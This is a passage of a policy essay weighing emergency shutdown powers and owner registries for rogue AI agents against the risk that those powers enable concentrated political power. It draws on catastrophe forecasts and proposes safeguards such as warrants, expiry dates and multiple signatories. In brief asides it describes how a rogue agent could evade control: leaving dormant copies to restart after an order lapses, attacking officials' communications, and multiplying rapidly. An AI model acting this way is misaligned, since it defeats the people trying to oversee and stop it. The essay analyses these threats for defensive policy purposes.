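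These reviews also concern models under a developer's control, as does METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They provide little evidence about agents that have no owner and run on rented servers. There is even less evidence about concentrated power, because no outside evaluator gets comparable access to presidents' and generals' plans for using AI.

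### Estimates of a catastrophe from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI is the immediate cause and at least 10% of the world's population dies. A panel of experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Four leading AI models gave a median of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, and their individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI models now match the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050.

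Some people who work on AI safety are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Nikola Jurkovic, one of METR's October reviewers, has warned of a 50% risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), but "risk to humanity" is too vague to compare with the other figures. Steckler thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by force, but considers poorly controlled AI a large and immediate danger, especially in the military (*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, 2026).

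The next table shows how much these differences matter. It gives the most percentage points a control could add to the probability of an equally bad seizure of power and still be justified, before counting ordinary costs.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Control removes 5% of it | Control removes 25% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (experts, by 2030) | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| 2% (experts, by 2050) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
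| 6% (AI models, by 2050) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% (Hubinger, within ten years) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The highest figure is more than 160 times the lowest. All of the figures probably overstate the case for controls on rogue agents, because the forecasts also include catastrophes that such controls would not affect, such as an attack by people using AI that obeys them.

### Estimates of a seizure of power

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure comes from personal guesses and a simple model, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is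 11.5%.

The breakdown is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could stop it. If this is roughly right, giving a president's appointees a shutdown power might reduce the smaller part of the risk but increase the larger part.

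*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives expert estimates of both risks on the same scale. In three survey rounds in late 2025, 272 experts each rated risks within their expertise. They estimated an 18% chance that centralised power would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures, and about a 17% chance that misalignment would. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimates fell to 11% and 9%.

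The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for centralised power runs from about 12% to 25%. The survey also defined a catastrophe much more broadly than the forecasting institute did. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough, and "power centralization" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as political control. Neither figure can therefore be used as the chance of a dictatorship or a rogue-agent disaster. The experts did expect sensible measures to reduce both dangers, so they evidently did not think that every safeguard against one worsens the other. But the survey did not specify the measures, and the experts may have had different policies in mind.

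### How limits could reverse the result

No one can calculate from these numbers whether a given control passes the test. It is easier to judge whether changing the control's design would lower ΔP more than ΔR.

Suppose a shutdown power with no limits removes 0.5 points of risk from rogue agents but adds 0.6 points of risk from concentrated power, so it does more harm than good. Now suppose legal limits halve the added risk to 0.3 points but cause delays, so the power removes only 0.4 points of risk from rogue agents. The power then has a net benefit of 0.1 points before ordinary costs.

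Limits on a registry can be stricter than limits on shutdown orders, because a host can stop a harmful agent without knowing who owns it, and investigators can usually wait a day for the owner's name.

### Narrow triggers and warrants

The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger is very broad, but it may come too late because an incident must already have occurred. A better trigger would require evidence that a system was acting outside its developer's control and had caused serious harm or was about to. Similarly, a registry could release a name only when investigators had linked a particular agent to a crime on a short list.

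In an emergency, officials may not yet have the facts that a narrow trigger requires. In July, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. Under pressure, officials might stretch the trigger's wording, as government lawyers stretched the wording of a law to justify collecting phone records in bulk.

The Act requires no court approval before a shutdown. A warrant requirement would make a judge check whether the facts meet the trigger. Alternatively, Congress could let the Secretary act alone, with the order lapsing after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it. A judge could also approve in advance each release of a name from a registry.

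However, a judge who hears only from officials, late at night and about unfamiliar technology, will rarely refuse an order. Federal courts approve nearly all requests for delayed-notice search warrants. Many of those requests may be sound, but such a high approval rate suggests that requiring a warrant is only a modest check on its own. The check would be stronger if an independent technical expert had a duty to argue against the order.

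### Automatic expiry

The Act sets no end date for a shutdown order or for the power to issue one. An order could instead expire after seven days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence, and the Act itself could expire after three years. A registry could delete the link between an agent and its owner a year after the agent stopped running.

An expiry date is least effective when the emergency is still going on at the deadline, because few legislators will vote to end a power in the middle of an attack. Even in calmer times, Congress has usually renewed surveillance laws. South Africa's constitution makes repeated extensions harder. A state of emergency there ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs only a simple majority, but later ones need 60%.

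A fixed date also creates a technical problem, because a rogue agent that knew the date could leave dormant copies of itself and restart them the day after the order lapsed. Officials could reduce this danger by ending an order in stages, restoring access first to the customers they understand well.

### Several signatures

The Act requires the Secretary to consult two other senior officials but not to get their agreement. Even if all three had to sign, a determined president could probably get every signature, because the president can dismiss them all. A judge or someone chosen by the opposition party would be a more independent signatory.

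Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but slows down a justified order. Suppose each of three independent people would approve an abusive order 20% of the time, and the government can reach each of them within an hour 90% of the time. Assume they always approve a justified order once reached.

| Rule | Abusive order goes through | Justified order goes through within an hour |
|---|---|---|
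| One named person signs | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three sign | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three sign | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Letting any two of three signatories approve an order is safer and faster than relying on one person. Requiring all three prevents far more abuse, but more than a quarter of justified orders would not be approved within the first hour. A hostile agent could make the delays worse by attacking one signatory's phone and email. A middle option is to let any two signatories order a short suspension but require all three to extend it.

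A registry could use the stricter rule from the start. Waiting a day for a name would hinder few investigations, except when the agent's owner was about to launch more copies.

### Separating data from enforcement

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give nearly every task to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would receive companies' incident reports, investigate with subpoenas, decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order, check that the company obeyed, set the fine and hear the first appeal. An official who wanted to misuse these powers would need little help from outside the department.

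Congress could give the reports and investigations to a separate body, which would have to certify an incident before the department could act. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests independent AI oversight bodies with subpoena power, which could fill this role. In a registry, one office would hold owners' names but have no power to block agents. A second office would block harmful agents using only their pseudonyms, without being able to browse the names.

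During an outbreak, officials would want to connect the two offices' systems to save time. They might promise to disconnect them afterwards, but by then other agencies could have copied the data. The separation would be more likely to last if the two offices used different encryption keys and a judge had to approve any bulk transfer. The separate body would also need protection from dismissals like those that left the surveillance oversight board without a quorum.

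### Public reports

The Act sets no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress on each order and does not require a public version. The company would have to notify the system's users about the order "to the extent practicable". Read literally, this covers every user of the model even if the order suspends only one account, so secret suspensions would be difficult.

But a company might suspend an account after an informal request from the department, leaving no order to report or challenge. Congress could require companies to disclose such requests. For a registry, the government could publish how many names it obtained each month and for what kinds of crime, without naming anyone under investigation.

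In an emergency, officials will argue that a public report would warn the rogue agent or its backers. That may be true for a few days, especially if the agent can read the news. A fixed delay of, say, 30 days would address this objection better than letting the officials whose conduct the report describes choose the date. But publication alone does not restrain anyone, as the yearly counts of delayed-notice searches show.

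### Appeals

Under the Act, only the company that receives a shutdown order can appeal, so a hospital or newspaper that loses its AI system cannot. The court has no deadline for deciding the appeal, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a ruling can take months. An amendment could let affected customers appeal too and require a decision within ten days. Once an investigation was over, a registry could tell owners that it had released their names, so that they could challenge the release.

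Suspending a shutdown during an appeal could be dangerous. If a population of agents doubled every two and a half days, it would quadruple during a five-day suspension. But if the order stays in force, the appeal may come too late for a small firm that depends on the model. Congress could keep the order in force during the appeal and require the government to compensate customers if a court later found the order unlawful. The Act already tells the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. Having to pay compensation would give the department a reason to try those measures before a full shutdown.
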